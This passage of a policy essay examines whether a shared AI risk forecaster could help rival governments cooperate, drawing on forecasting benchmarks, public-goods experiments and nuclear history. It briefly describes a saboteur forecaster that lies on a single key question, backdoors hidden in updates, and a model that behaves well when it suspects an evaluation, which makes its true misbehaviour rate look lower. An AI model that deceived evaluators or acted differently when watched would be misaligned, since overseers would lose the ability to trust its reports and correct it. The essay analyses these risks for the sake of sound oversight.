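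If each government ran its own copy of the jointly built forecaster, it could keep its questions private, which matters because questions can be as revealing as answers. A government that asked how soon its rival could detect a hidden data centre would not want the rival to see the question. But each government could also secretly alter its own copy. So for forecasts meant to support an agreement, officials from both countries could check that the two copies were still identical, enter the same question and evidence, and publish the results together.

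### Secrets that neither side will share

A jointly built forecaster would still lack some of the most important evidence. Suppose the public evidence gives a 30% chance that an American laboratory will automate AI research by the end of 2028. Washington knows of an unreleased system and enters this fact into its own copy of the forecaster, which raises its estimate to 60%. Beijing's copy still gives 30%. If Washington announces the higher figure without revealing the system, Beijing must again judge a claim that Washington could make whether or not it were true.

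In principle, the two governments could encrypt their secret inputs and compute a joint forecast without either seeing the other's data. This would protect the secrets but would not show that they were true. Kydd argues that human mediators face the same problem, because a state that gains by bluffing its opponent also gains by bluffing a mediator who will pass the claim on. If a reputable forecaster accepted secret claims without checking them, it would make a bluff more credible.

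The forecaster could instead publish conditional estimates, such as 30% if no laboratory has a system with a certain ability and 60% if one does. Both governments could accept these figures while disagreeing about which condition held. Inspectors might settle some of that disagreement with physical evidence such as chip purchases, satellite images of data centres and the centres' electricity use. This evidence would reveal a good deal about how much computing power was in use, but much less about a new training method that used it more efficiently.

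### Track records and disputes

The governments could score the forecaster's public record with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. The scores would help the governments detect a system that was regularly overconfident or biased toward one side, though how accurately anyone can forecast AI is a separate question.

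A forecaster's track record is better evidence of its skill than of its honesty, because the record would not expose a single well-chosen lie. Suppose a system answers 499 questions honestly, and on one more it gives a probability of 50% when the evidence supports 10%. If the event does not happen, the lie worsens the system's average Brier score by about 0.0005, which nobody would notice. A saboteur would want the forecaster to be excellent on every other question, so that people would trust it on the one that mattered.

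The governments would also need to agree in advance on rules for disputes. Either government could have the right to demand a new run with one assumption changed, provided that both results were published. A panel with equal numbers from each side, and a neutral member to break ties, could decide how questions had resolved. Updates would need the same inspection as the original system, because they could just as easily contain a backdoor. Even with these rules, a government that disliked a forecast could claim that new evidence had made it obsolete, as American officials did with early findings on the seismic detection of nuclear tests.

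### Comparing two national systems

The two governments could avoid much of this work by building separate forecasters and comparing the results. Each would trust its own engineers, and neither would have to share training data or worry about the other planting a backdoor. The arrangement also fits Kydd's result, since any advice to show restraint would come to each government from a source on its side.

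Agreement between the systems is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose the probability of danger is 50% before any alarm, and each system raises an alarm in 80% of cases where the danger is real and 20% of cases where it is not. An alarm from one system raises the probability to 80%. An alarm from the second raises it to 94% if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 80% if they always make the same mistakes.

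A government would also learn nothing from a rival's published alarm if the rival would have issued it whether or not the danger was real. Washington and Beijing might each suspect the other of publishing whatever would slow its competitor's laboratories. Each could most easily believe an announcement that hurt the government making it, such as an American forecast that American systems were the more dangerous ones.

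Joint inspection can reduce this problem without a joint system. Each government could give the other a copy of its forecaster to test, although, as Shulman warned, the leader might refuse. Both could also seal their forecasts and open them at the same time, so that neither could adjust its figure after seeing the other's. If the forecasts differed, analysts could exchange assumptions one at a time to find which ones caused the difference. For instance, they might find that a gap between 10% and 40% came almost entirely from different estimates of how often safety tests miss a dangerous ability. The two countries could then measure that rate together.

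## How far AI capabilities and risks can be forecast

Even a forecaster that both governments trusted would help them only if its forecasts were accurate. Anyone can check forecasts of next month's interest rates, because there are many such forecasts and the outcomes are soon known. It is far harder to check a forecast that a laboratory has a 50% chance of automating AI research by the end of 2029, or that doing so has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe.

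### What a good score proves

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting the probability they really believe. The Brier score, or squared error, has this property. Suppose an analyst thinks an event is 70% likely. Reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% gives 0.25, which is worse. In general, an analyst who believes p and reports q can expect

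p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

Under a squared-error score, the expected penalty is the sum of one term for the event's uncertainty and another for misreporting. Without the squaring, the rule would reward false confidence. An analyst who believes an event is 70% likely would then expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% but only 0.30 for reporting 100%.

Even a proper scoring rule provides little evidence about which forecaster is right on rare events. Suppose the true chance of an AI disaster is 10%, and one forecaster says 10% while another says 1%. Nine times out of ten there is no disaster, and the forecaster who said 1% gets the better score. The more accurate forecaster would win on average over many such questions, but it would take about 180 independent ones to clearly distinguish the lead from luck, and there will never be that many about AI disasters.

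A good record on other questions shows that a forecaster weighs evidence sensibly and isn't routinely overconfident, but it doesn't show that this skill carries over to a technology without precedent.

### AI forecasters against the best people

AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. Much of the evidence comes from ForecastBench, an ongoing test that compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Some of its questions are about data series such as share prices. Others come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and often require judgement about one-off events.

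The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported that in an early round of ForecastBench, the best model scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything earns 0.25 on the ordinary Brier scale. The gap was still 0.017 when the institute published *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, which projected parity for November 2026. Parity came sooner, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which reported in July that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the measured one 41% of the time. Cassi's system was also the first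 AI to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

The comparison is indirect because the superforecasters last gave predictions in 2024, on different questions from those the newest systems answer. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty, but it acknowledges that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

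Metaculus, a forecasting platform, avoids the problem by giving people and bots the same questions. Metaculus reports that its spring 2026 tournament had 173 bots and 297 scored questions, all resolving between January and May. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's head-to-head scores against professional forecasters. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

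| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant win for the professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer score is for a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so a joint forecast that weighted every country's system equally for fairness might be much less accurate. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

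Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the result, objects to ForecastBench's choice of questions. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the market questions include whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can settle. A more serious worry is that AI does best where data are plentiful, and rival governments would want forecasts on matters with little data.

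### Forecasts of AI itself

AI progress has been unusually hard to forecast. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did so, and the forecast's Brier score was therefore 0.9025, close to the worst possible score of 1.

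One bad miss is weak evidence of bias, since events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence. Governments could correct for such a bias by assuming that AI will arrive sooner than forecasters expect, but they would not know how much sooner. Some experts whom Alexander consulted doubt that there is a problem at all.

Forecasters also seem to have underestimated how soon AI would become good at forecasting. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the fifth round of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member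 of the public by 2033. Within five months the leading systems had probably drawn level. Several of the superforecasters had added that an early AI win would mean little, partly because new systems entered every two weeks and one would eventually pass the mark by luck.

### Experts who argued and barely moved

Forecasters cannot yet show that they are accurate on the largest risks, and in one tournament months of debate hardly narrowed their disagreement about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts from June to October 2022, and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. At the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

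Short-term accuracy has not shown whether to believe the experts or the superforecasters. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's near-term questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups had been equally accurate overall.

The institute then ran an adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, between 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. After weeks of reading and discussion, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.1% to 0.12%. To move from 0.1% to 25%, a sceptic would need evidence about 333 times as likely in a world headed for catastrophe as in one that was not. For the medians at the end of the project,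 this ratio was still about 200.

Misunderstanding does not seem to explain why the two groups changed their views so little, because each could describe the other's case. They began with different assumptions about how quickly the world can change and how much proof an alarming claim needs, and few events in the near future would test those assumptions. One of the best tests they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude before 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. Much of the dispute was about timing, because the groups were closer over a much longer period. For a broader set of bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years, the sceptics' median forecast was 30% and the worried group's was 40%.

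These were volunteers with no national interest to defend, and governments might do worse. The gap between the two groups would matter for policy. State A in the earlier example tolerates a risk of up to about 6%, so it would choose a freeze if it believed the worried group and a race if it believed the sceptics.

### Disputed measurements

Clear results from tests of AI systems might bring experts to agree, but the tests themselves are in dispute. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that the company's models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning aims or behaviour that their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined that argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably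 low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The company and its reviewers reached the same verdict for different reasons, and the reasons matter more for a forecast than the verdict does. The risk may stay low if training has made the models safe, but if they are merely too weak to do much harm, it will rise as they improve. The models are improving quickly, and their capabilities are getting harder to measure, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

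A second review concerned the danger that AI might speed up AI research itself, for which Anthropic has set an early warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR had unusually wide access to Anthropic's private data for this work, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain.

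Anthropic withheld most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance. Rival states would have even more reason to withhold such evidence from each other.

Tests also mislead if a model behaves differently when it suspects that it is being tested. When Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96% of cases whether it was in an alignment evaluation. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

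Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of certain real tasks but never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of trials and never in real use, evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of trials, a twenty-fifth of the true rate. Two governments could each run the trials and get the same wrong figure. AISI's 96% does not show that suspicion made the model behave any better. A model that was equally suspicious in real use would behave equally well there, at least until something convinced it that the situation was real.

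The limitations Anthropic lists in its own report include hidden abilities, sudden changes as models grow, and the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model may get good results only because training taught it to do well on the tests. The 10% in a shared risk assessment would therefore depend heavily on judgement, which either government could reject without disputing any measurement.

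### Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast of AI risk may change how governments act, and so change the risk. Suppose the chance of disaster is 40% if nobody reacts, and every 10 points of published risk prompt enough caution to remove 5 points of real risk. Publishing a forecast of 40% would lower the risk to 20%, while publishing 20% would lower it only to 30%. Only a forecast of about 27% would be accurate. The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in 1954 that an accurate public forecast exists as long as the outcome stays within limits and responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

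Governments' willingness to sign a treaty may change abruptly, rather than gradually, as the published risk rises. Suppose the two governments will sign a treaty that cuts the risk to 5% if the published risk is at least 30%, and will otherwise race and face a risk of 40%. No single published figure can then be accurate, because publishing 30% or more leads to a risk of 5% and publishing anything lower leads to a risk of 40%.

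A successful warning can also damage a forecaster's record. Suppose a forecaster publishes a 40% chance of disaster, the forecast leads states to sign a treaty, and no disaster follows. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16, while a rival who said 5% gets 0.0025 (lower is better). A forecaster that cared about its reputation, or an AI system trained to minimise its score, would have a reason to leave out the warnings that do the most good. Forecasters can avoid both problems by publishing two figures, such as 40% without a treaty and 5% with one, but these are much harder to score.

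### Forecasting what a treaty would do

At most one of the two figures can be checked against what happens, and if the governments sign, one decade without a disaster is weak evidence even for the 5%. Pozniak and Sania add that the consequences of a diplomatic decision can take years to appear and are hard to trace to any single choice. The parties may also disagree about what counts as success.

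Even correct conditional forecasts can mislead, because the conditions that lead governments to sign a treaty can also affect the risk of disaster. Suppose relations between two states are equally likely to be warm or hostile. If relations are warm, the states sign with 80% probability and the risk of disaster is 10%. If relations are hostile, they sign with 20% probability and the risk is 30%. The treaty itself has no effect on the risk. The risk is still 14% when they sign and 26% when they don't, because they are more likely to sign when relations are warm. A minister who took this difference as the effect of signing would wrongly conclude that the treaty nearly halves the risk.

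Separate forecasts for warm and hostile relations would solve the problem in this case by showing that the treaty changes nothing. Real forecasts would have to allow for many such factors. Ten factors with two values each make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human panel, but Alexander notes that an AI could handle them at a higher computing cost. This method works only if someone has thought of the factors that matter.

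AI systems have also been worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute found a significant shortfall about a year before Alexander wrote, and the experts he consulted in November 2026 thought AI still trailed the best superforecasters. The institute is now studying causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what that decision caused. Success there would be encouraging, but researchers cannot test forecasts about the United States and China in the same way.

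Pozniak and Sania recommend checking the steps of an AI system's reasoning when outcomes cannot be checked. For a treaty, those steps might include estimates of how often inspectors would find a hidden data centre and how quickly a state that cheated could pull ahead. Inspectors could measure how often they find hidden sites by running trial searches for ones their own side had concealed. How quickly a cheating state could pull ahead depends on future AI capabilities, the subject on which forecasters have done worst.

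## Experiments on whether knowing the danger point brings cooperation

Forecasters may never be able to say exactly where AI becomes dangerous, so it matters how precise a shared forecast must be to change what rivals do. Economists and psychologists have studied a similar question with threshold public-goods games. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common fund. If the fund reaches a set amount, the players keep the rest of their money, but if it falls short, they all risk losing most of it. The researchers usually had climate change in mind, but contributing to the fund could represent any restraint that works only if enough people take part.

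*The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (Milinski et al., 2008) tested whether groups cooperate more when a shared loss is more likely. Students played in groups of six. Each player started with €40 and could contribute €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. A group needed to raise €120, an average of €20 per player. If it fell short, its players lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. Of the ten groups at each level of risk, five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

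At the lowest risk, the players had a good financial reason not to contribute. A player who gives a fair share keeps €20 if the group succeeds. If nobody gives anything, each player can expect to keep €36 at a 10% risk, €20 at 50% and €4 at 90%. Learning that a risk is high can therefore change behaviour, but half the groups failed even at a 90% risk. The players could not communicate, which probably made it harder for them to trust one another.

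### A known threshold and a vague one

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment that let players communicate and varied what they knew. The 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student had €31, of which €11 could be spent on chips for the common fund. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

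Suppose nine players each buy 15 chips. If the tenth does the same, that player spends €6 and ends with €32.50. If the tenth buys nothing, that player saves the €6, but the group misses the target and the player ends with €22.75. A player who trusts the others to contribute therefore does better by contributing too. This is an assurance game, and the players' only problem is to coordinate. In Barrett's account of the theory, the natural consequences of missing the target enforce the agreement.

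The incentive changes if the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips. Within that range, one more chip lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player. With the €0.05 payment, a €1 chip is worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the player who buys it. Each player does better by not buying, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

The students behaved much as this reasoning predicts. When the threshold was known, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had broken a pledge. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, only one group brought its chance of the loss below 100%, to 93%. On average, these groups proposed a target of 166 chips, pledged 158 and bought 77.

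In a second paper, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Buying an expensive chip costs a player €0.95 after the €0.05 payment, so it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much expected loss. Cooperation can therefore hold if

width of the range ≤ loss from disaster / net cost of one chip = 15 / 0.95 ≈ 15.8 chips.

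| Possible threshold | Expected loss one more chip prevents, per player | Groups certain to avoid disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15 (if it completes the target) | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | 0 of 10 |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | 0 of 10 |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | 0 of 10 |

The other six groups in the 145–155 game each had at least a 30% chance of escaping. The break between the second and third rows is where the formula predicts, but the exact success rates are rough because each row has only ten groups. The results for the first and last rows match those of the 2012 paper, so the two papers probably share some data and should not count as independent tests.

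### A warning that arrives late

The players in these games knew the range from the start, whereas a shared AI forecast would reach governments that were already competing. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) came closer to that situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Their 240 participants played a ten-round game much like Milinski's in groups of six. Each had $40 and would lose 90% of any remaining money if the group missed the threshold. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The rest began with a range of $0–$240, and after five rounds some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it had narrowed.

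Groups that knew the threshold had a 90% chance of avoiding disaster on average, against 42% for those given the full range. Groups given a narrower range of $84–$156 did no better, with a 38% chance. Narrowing the range to $108–$132 raised contributions to about the level of the groups that knew the threshold, and raised the chance of avoiding disaster to 61%. The increase to 61% was not statistically significant, so the evidence that a late warning can prevent disaster is only suggestive.

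Even with the precise warning, most groups were not cautious. If each player had contributed $22, the group would have reached $132 and removed all the danger, but only two of the ten groups gave that much. Most aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left a roughly even chance of disaster. Governments given a range for AI's danger point might also aim for the middle.

Hurlstone and colleagues also point out that the best way to learn where a threshold lies is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop. This would be a serious problem for AI if the clearest evidence of danger came from the most capable systems.

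### From chips to AI systems

In these games, players cooperated without knowing how bad the disaster would be, as long as they knew the threshold that would trigger it. If that holds for states, the most useful forecast would be an estimate of how far AI development could go before it became dangerous. A forecast of a 10% chance of catastrophe by a certain date does not give governments such a limit. Nobody knows of a danger point for AI, and it may shift over time. Better algorithms can get more out of the same chips, so a ceiling on computing power that was safe one year might not be safe the next. Even when the threshold was uncertain, the players knew that every value in the range was equally likely, while AI experts disagree about the odds.

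States would not necessarily need to know the danger point to within 10%, because the formula shows that the precision required depends on the stakes. The loss in the experiments was only about 16 times the net cost of a chip. If a disaster were 1,000 times as bad for a state as giving up one small advance in AI, states could still cooperate with a danger zone 1,000 advances wide. A vague forecast of an extreme disaster might therefore be enough for cooperation. But a state that thought it would win the race could also place a high value on each advance, which would raise the precision required.

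None of these games had a prize for being first. Suppose the player who bought the fewest chips won a bonus that survived the disaster. In the game with a known threshold of 150, a bonus of more than €9.75 would make it profitable to betray nine cooperating players. If the bonus were lost in the disaster, it would not tempt a player whose betrayal was certain to cause the disaster. It could still tempt a player if the threshold were not known exactly, because that player might win the bonus and avoid the disaster.

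The players were also mostly students who could lose a few tens of euros or dollars. They decided only for themselves, and most could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Governments have more time, more ways to retaliate and far more to lose, but they also have to satisfy generals, companies and voters. The experiments are better evidence of how knowledge changes incentives than of how often states would succeed.

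### When it is better to agree before learning

Narrowing the range could help these players because they all faced the same loss. But knowledge can make agreement harder when it shows which states will gain and which will lose. States that do not know this are behind a "veil of uncertainty", and may accept terms that one of them would refuse if it knew.

Suppose two states again value winning at 1, losing at 0.4 and disaster at 0. Both value a freeze at 0.6, and a race carries a 20% risk of disaster. While each thinks it has an even chance of winning, a race is worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 to each, so both prefer the freeze. Then a shared forecast gives State A an 80% chance of winning. A race is now worth 0.704 to A and 0.416 to B, so A refuses to sign. The race is still worth less to the two states together than the freeze, 1.12 against 1.20, but B would now have to compensate A with at least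 0.104 to get its signature.

Kolstad (2005), in *Piercing the Veil of Uncertainty in Transboundary Pollution Agreements*, measures how hard an agreement is to reach by the size of this payment. In his model of two countries that share a pollution problem, the payment needed is larger on average after they learn what each stands to gain. If the forecast in the example was equally likely to favour either state, both should want to sign before it arrived. A state that waited would have an even chance of getting 0.704 or 0.416, an average of 0.56, while one that signed at once would get 0.6.

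An agreement signed before the forecast may not last, because A would gain 0.104 by leaving once the forecast arrived. *John Rawls and compliance to climate change agreements* (Klaser, Sacconi and Faillo, 2021) reports a similar weakness in a laboratory game about leaving enough for later generations. Players who did not know which position they would occupy readily agreed on a sustainable plan, but even small rewards for breaking it could undermine compliance.

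Washington and Beijing also already know roughly which of them is ahead in AI. They are probably less sure who will lead in ten years, and a forecast that settled this could do the harm described here. A risk assessment that left out their relative positions would be safer.

With three or more countries, some can also stay out and benefit from the restraint of others. Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, modelled three countries that expect equal benefits from cutting pollution but later learn that their benefits differ. All three join a treaty if they negotiate before they learn this, but at most two join if they negotiate afterwards. Na and Shin conclude that better scientific information may leave society worse off.

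*Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008) shows that learning can hurt even when all countries face the same damage. Suppose each of ten countries gains 1 by polluting, and each polluter does either 0.3 or 0.6 of damage to every country, with equal probability. A treaty's members will stop polluting only if doing so benefits them as a group, which takes four members if the damage is low and two if it is high. Any further member would leave, because the others would still refrain from polluting without it. Learning that the damage is high therefore shrinks the treaty.

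If the ten countries know the damage before they negotiate, their combined loss averages 26. If they never learn it, they act on the average damage of 0.45, three countries join the treaty, and the expected loss is 24.5. The expected loss is highest, at 30, if they learn the damage after joining but before deciding whether to stop polluting. Only two countries then join, and they stop only if the damage proves high. With only two countries in the model, both would always be needed and learning would do no harm, so the result is more relevant to a treaty among many AI powers than to one between the United States and China.

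The theory's results also depend on its assumptions. In *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, Finus and Pintassilgo let countries choose how much pollution to cut, not just whether to pollute. Learning the overall benefit of cuts then leaves countries better off, because they can match their effort to the problem. Learning who benefits most still leaves them worse off, unless they can compensate one another and there are at least ten of them. In *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements*, Fujita extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that the timing of learning made no significant difference.

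Historical evidence does not clearly favour early agreement either. Kolstad cites Richard Cooper's study of a century of public health agreements, which concluded that countries were unlikely to cooperate systematically while the benefits remained uncertain. Cooper's evidence concerns uncertainty about whether cooperation is worthwhile at all, whereas the veil is uncertainty about who gains from it. A shared forecast could reduce the first kind of uncertainty and leave much of the second in place, but only if the forecasters chose their questions with that aim.

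### Simulated AI races

Simulations of AI competition include the rivalry that the threshold games leave out. In Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, people act as governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. Players usually formed national blocs, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and cooperation usually required governments to take charge of their companies. Even when players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust one another and often resorted to deception.

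This is weak evidence about what real governments would do. It comes from the recollections of three lead facilitators, though an independent specialist questioned them systematically. The game was also meant to raise awareness of catastrophic AI risks, and its rules reflect its designers' views of how a race might go. The games did not include a controlled comparison of players with and without a trusted forecast. But they suggest that players who understand the danger can still find it hard to verify what their rivals are doing.

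In *GPS-Bench* (2026), language models played 13 governments, companies and other groups affected by the American restrictions on chip exports. Chipmakers and AI laboratories on both sides favoured adjusting the restrictions, but none of the 77 coalitions the models formed included both American and Chinese members. Each model was told its actor's aims and the limits it would not cross, so the division may largely reproduce the hostility already in those instructions.

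## How forecasts of a decisive weapon have affected arms races

Unlike players in the threshold games, who had nothing to gain by reaching the danger point first, a government that learns of a powerful new weapon may gain a great deal by getting it first. The early nuclear age shows how governments responded to news of such a weapon.

### The atomic bomb, 1940–41

In the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* of March 1940, the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that about a pound of uranium-235, a rare form of uranium, could make a bomb as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite. They warned that wind would spread the radioactivity and kill so many civilians that Britain might not want to use the bomb, but they still urged the government to start production at once. They argued that no shelter would work on a large scale, so the best answer to a German bomb was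 the threat of another. Britain therefore had to begin before Germany had one.

Frisch and Peierls had no evidence that Germany was working on a bomb. They thought it conceivable because the relevant physics was public, and suggested watching Germany's uranium purchases and the movements of a leading Munich chemist. They also thought it quite possible that no German had yet had the idea, and wanted their report kept secret in case a German got it from a rumour. Not knowing Germany's plans became a reason to build a bomb, since wrongly assuming that Germany had no project would be far worse than wrongly assuming that it had one.

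The British scientists of the MAUD Committee (1941) were at first more sceptical than convinced that an atomic bomb could be built. By July 1941 they had concluded that a bomb would need about 25 pounds of uranium-235 and that the material for the first could be ready by the end of 1943. They knew that Germany had gone to great trouble to obtain heavy water, but thought heavy water had little immediate military value. They also argued that the work would be worthwhile even if the war ended before a bomb was ready, because no nation would risk being without so decisive a weapon. That argument would apply to any government with a potential rival, even in peacetime.

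American scientists already feared a German lead. In May 1941, seven months before the United States entered the war, a panel under Arthur Compton warned in its *Report of the Uranium Committee* against letting an enemy be the first to use fission militarily. But the panel did not expect atomic bombs before 1945, and most American research then aimed to produce power. A further report in July disappointed Vannevar Bush, who directed military research. Days later he received a draft of the British findings, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme. President Roosevelt approved a faster effort in October, and in November the National Academy of Sciences (1941) advised that fission explosives might dominate warfare within a few years.

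Relations with Germany were also getting worse in those months, so the British forecast was not the only cause. But the fear of Germany already existed in May, before the British report gave Washington reason to think a bomb could be ready in time for the war. Germany never mounted a full-scale effort to build one. Allied investigators learned this in late 1944, but the American project continued.

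### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50

Physicists had known for years that a far more powerful bomb, which they called the "super", might be possible. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, told President Truman in November 1949 that physicists had made the first calculations in 1942. The official programme had allowed until about 1958 to produce the weapon.

The first Soviet atomic test, which Truman announced in September 1949, upset this timetable. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Lewis Strauss (1949) wrote that he believed his memorandum to fellow members of the Atomic Energy Commission after the announcement had prompted the new review of the super. The New York Review of Books quotes him as calling for a "quantum jump". The American view of the Soviet Union had changed much more than the forecast of what the super could do.

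The US Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the hydrogen bomb within five years. They saw no limit to its explosive power except the difficulty of delivering it. All eight members present opposed an all-out programme. Six, including the chairman, Robert Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge. They thought a test by a country that broke the pledge would probably be detectable, and that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

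The five members of the Atomic Energy Commission accepted the same technical premises in *Development of a "Super" Bomb*, which their chairman, David Lilienthal, sent to Truman that November. They agreed that the super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as the Hiroshima bomb, and that about ten supers might dangerously pollute the earth's atmosphere. The Soviet Union could probably build one about as quickly as the United States. By 1956 it might add little to the area that American forces could destroy in retaliation. The commissioners still split three to two, with Lilienthal and two others advising against building it. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow about international controls first and, if that failed, to go ahead provided the military agreed.

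These officials served one government, agreed on the facts and shared an enemy, but they still could not agree on what to do. Dean also proposed something close to a shared risk assessment, in which Washington would secretly tell the Kremlin how destructive the weapon would be to open talks on control. He admitted that Soviet leaders already generally knew the effects, so the message would have added little except that each side would know the other knew. Truman made no such approach before he decided.

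McMahon argued that the hydrogen bomb's destructiveness was a reason to build it. If it would achieve no more than existing bombs, he saw no reason to object to it in particular. If it was far more powerful, it could decide a war, since matching one that destroyed 1,000 square miles would take about 143 atomic bombs. He agreed that arms races lead to war and that American cities were the most exposed. But he thought catastrophe "all but certain" if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, and he would not rely on a pledge without inspection because secret plants would be hard to find.

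Truman reportedly asked his advisers whether the Soviets could build a hydrogen bomb, and they said the Soviets eventually could. In January 1950, he announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. A few months later, the National Security Council's *NSC 68* stated that the risk of an attack on the United States would greatly increase if the Soviet Union got the weapon first, and that the United States could put more pressure on Moscow if it got the weapon first.

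American officials were right that the Soviet Union was interested in a hydrogen bomb. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, by the physicist German Goncharov, traces the Soviet idea to a 1945 memo, and the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design* describes a group that began work on a proposal in 1948. The General Advisory Committee had thought it uncertain that the Soviets would succeed within a decade, but the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device in 1953.

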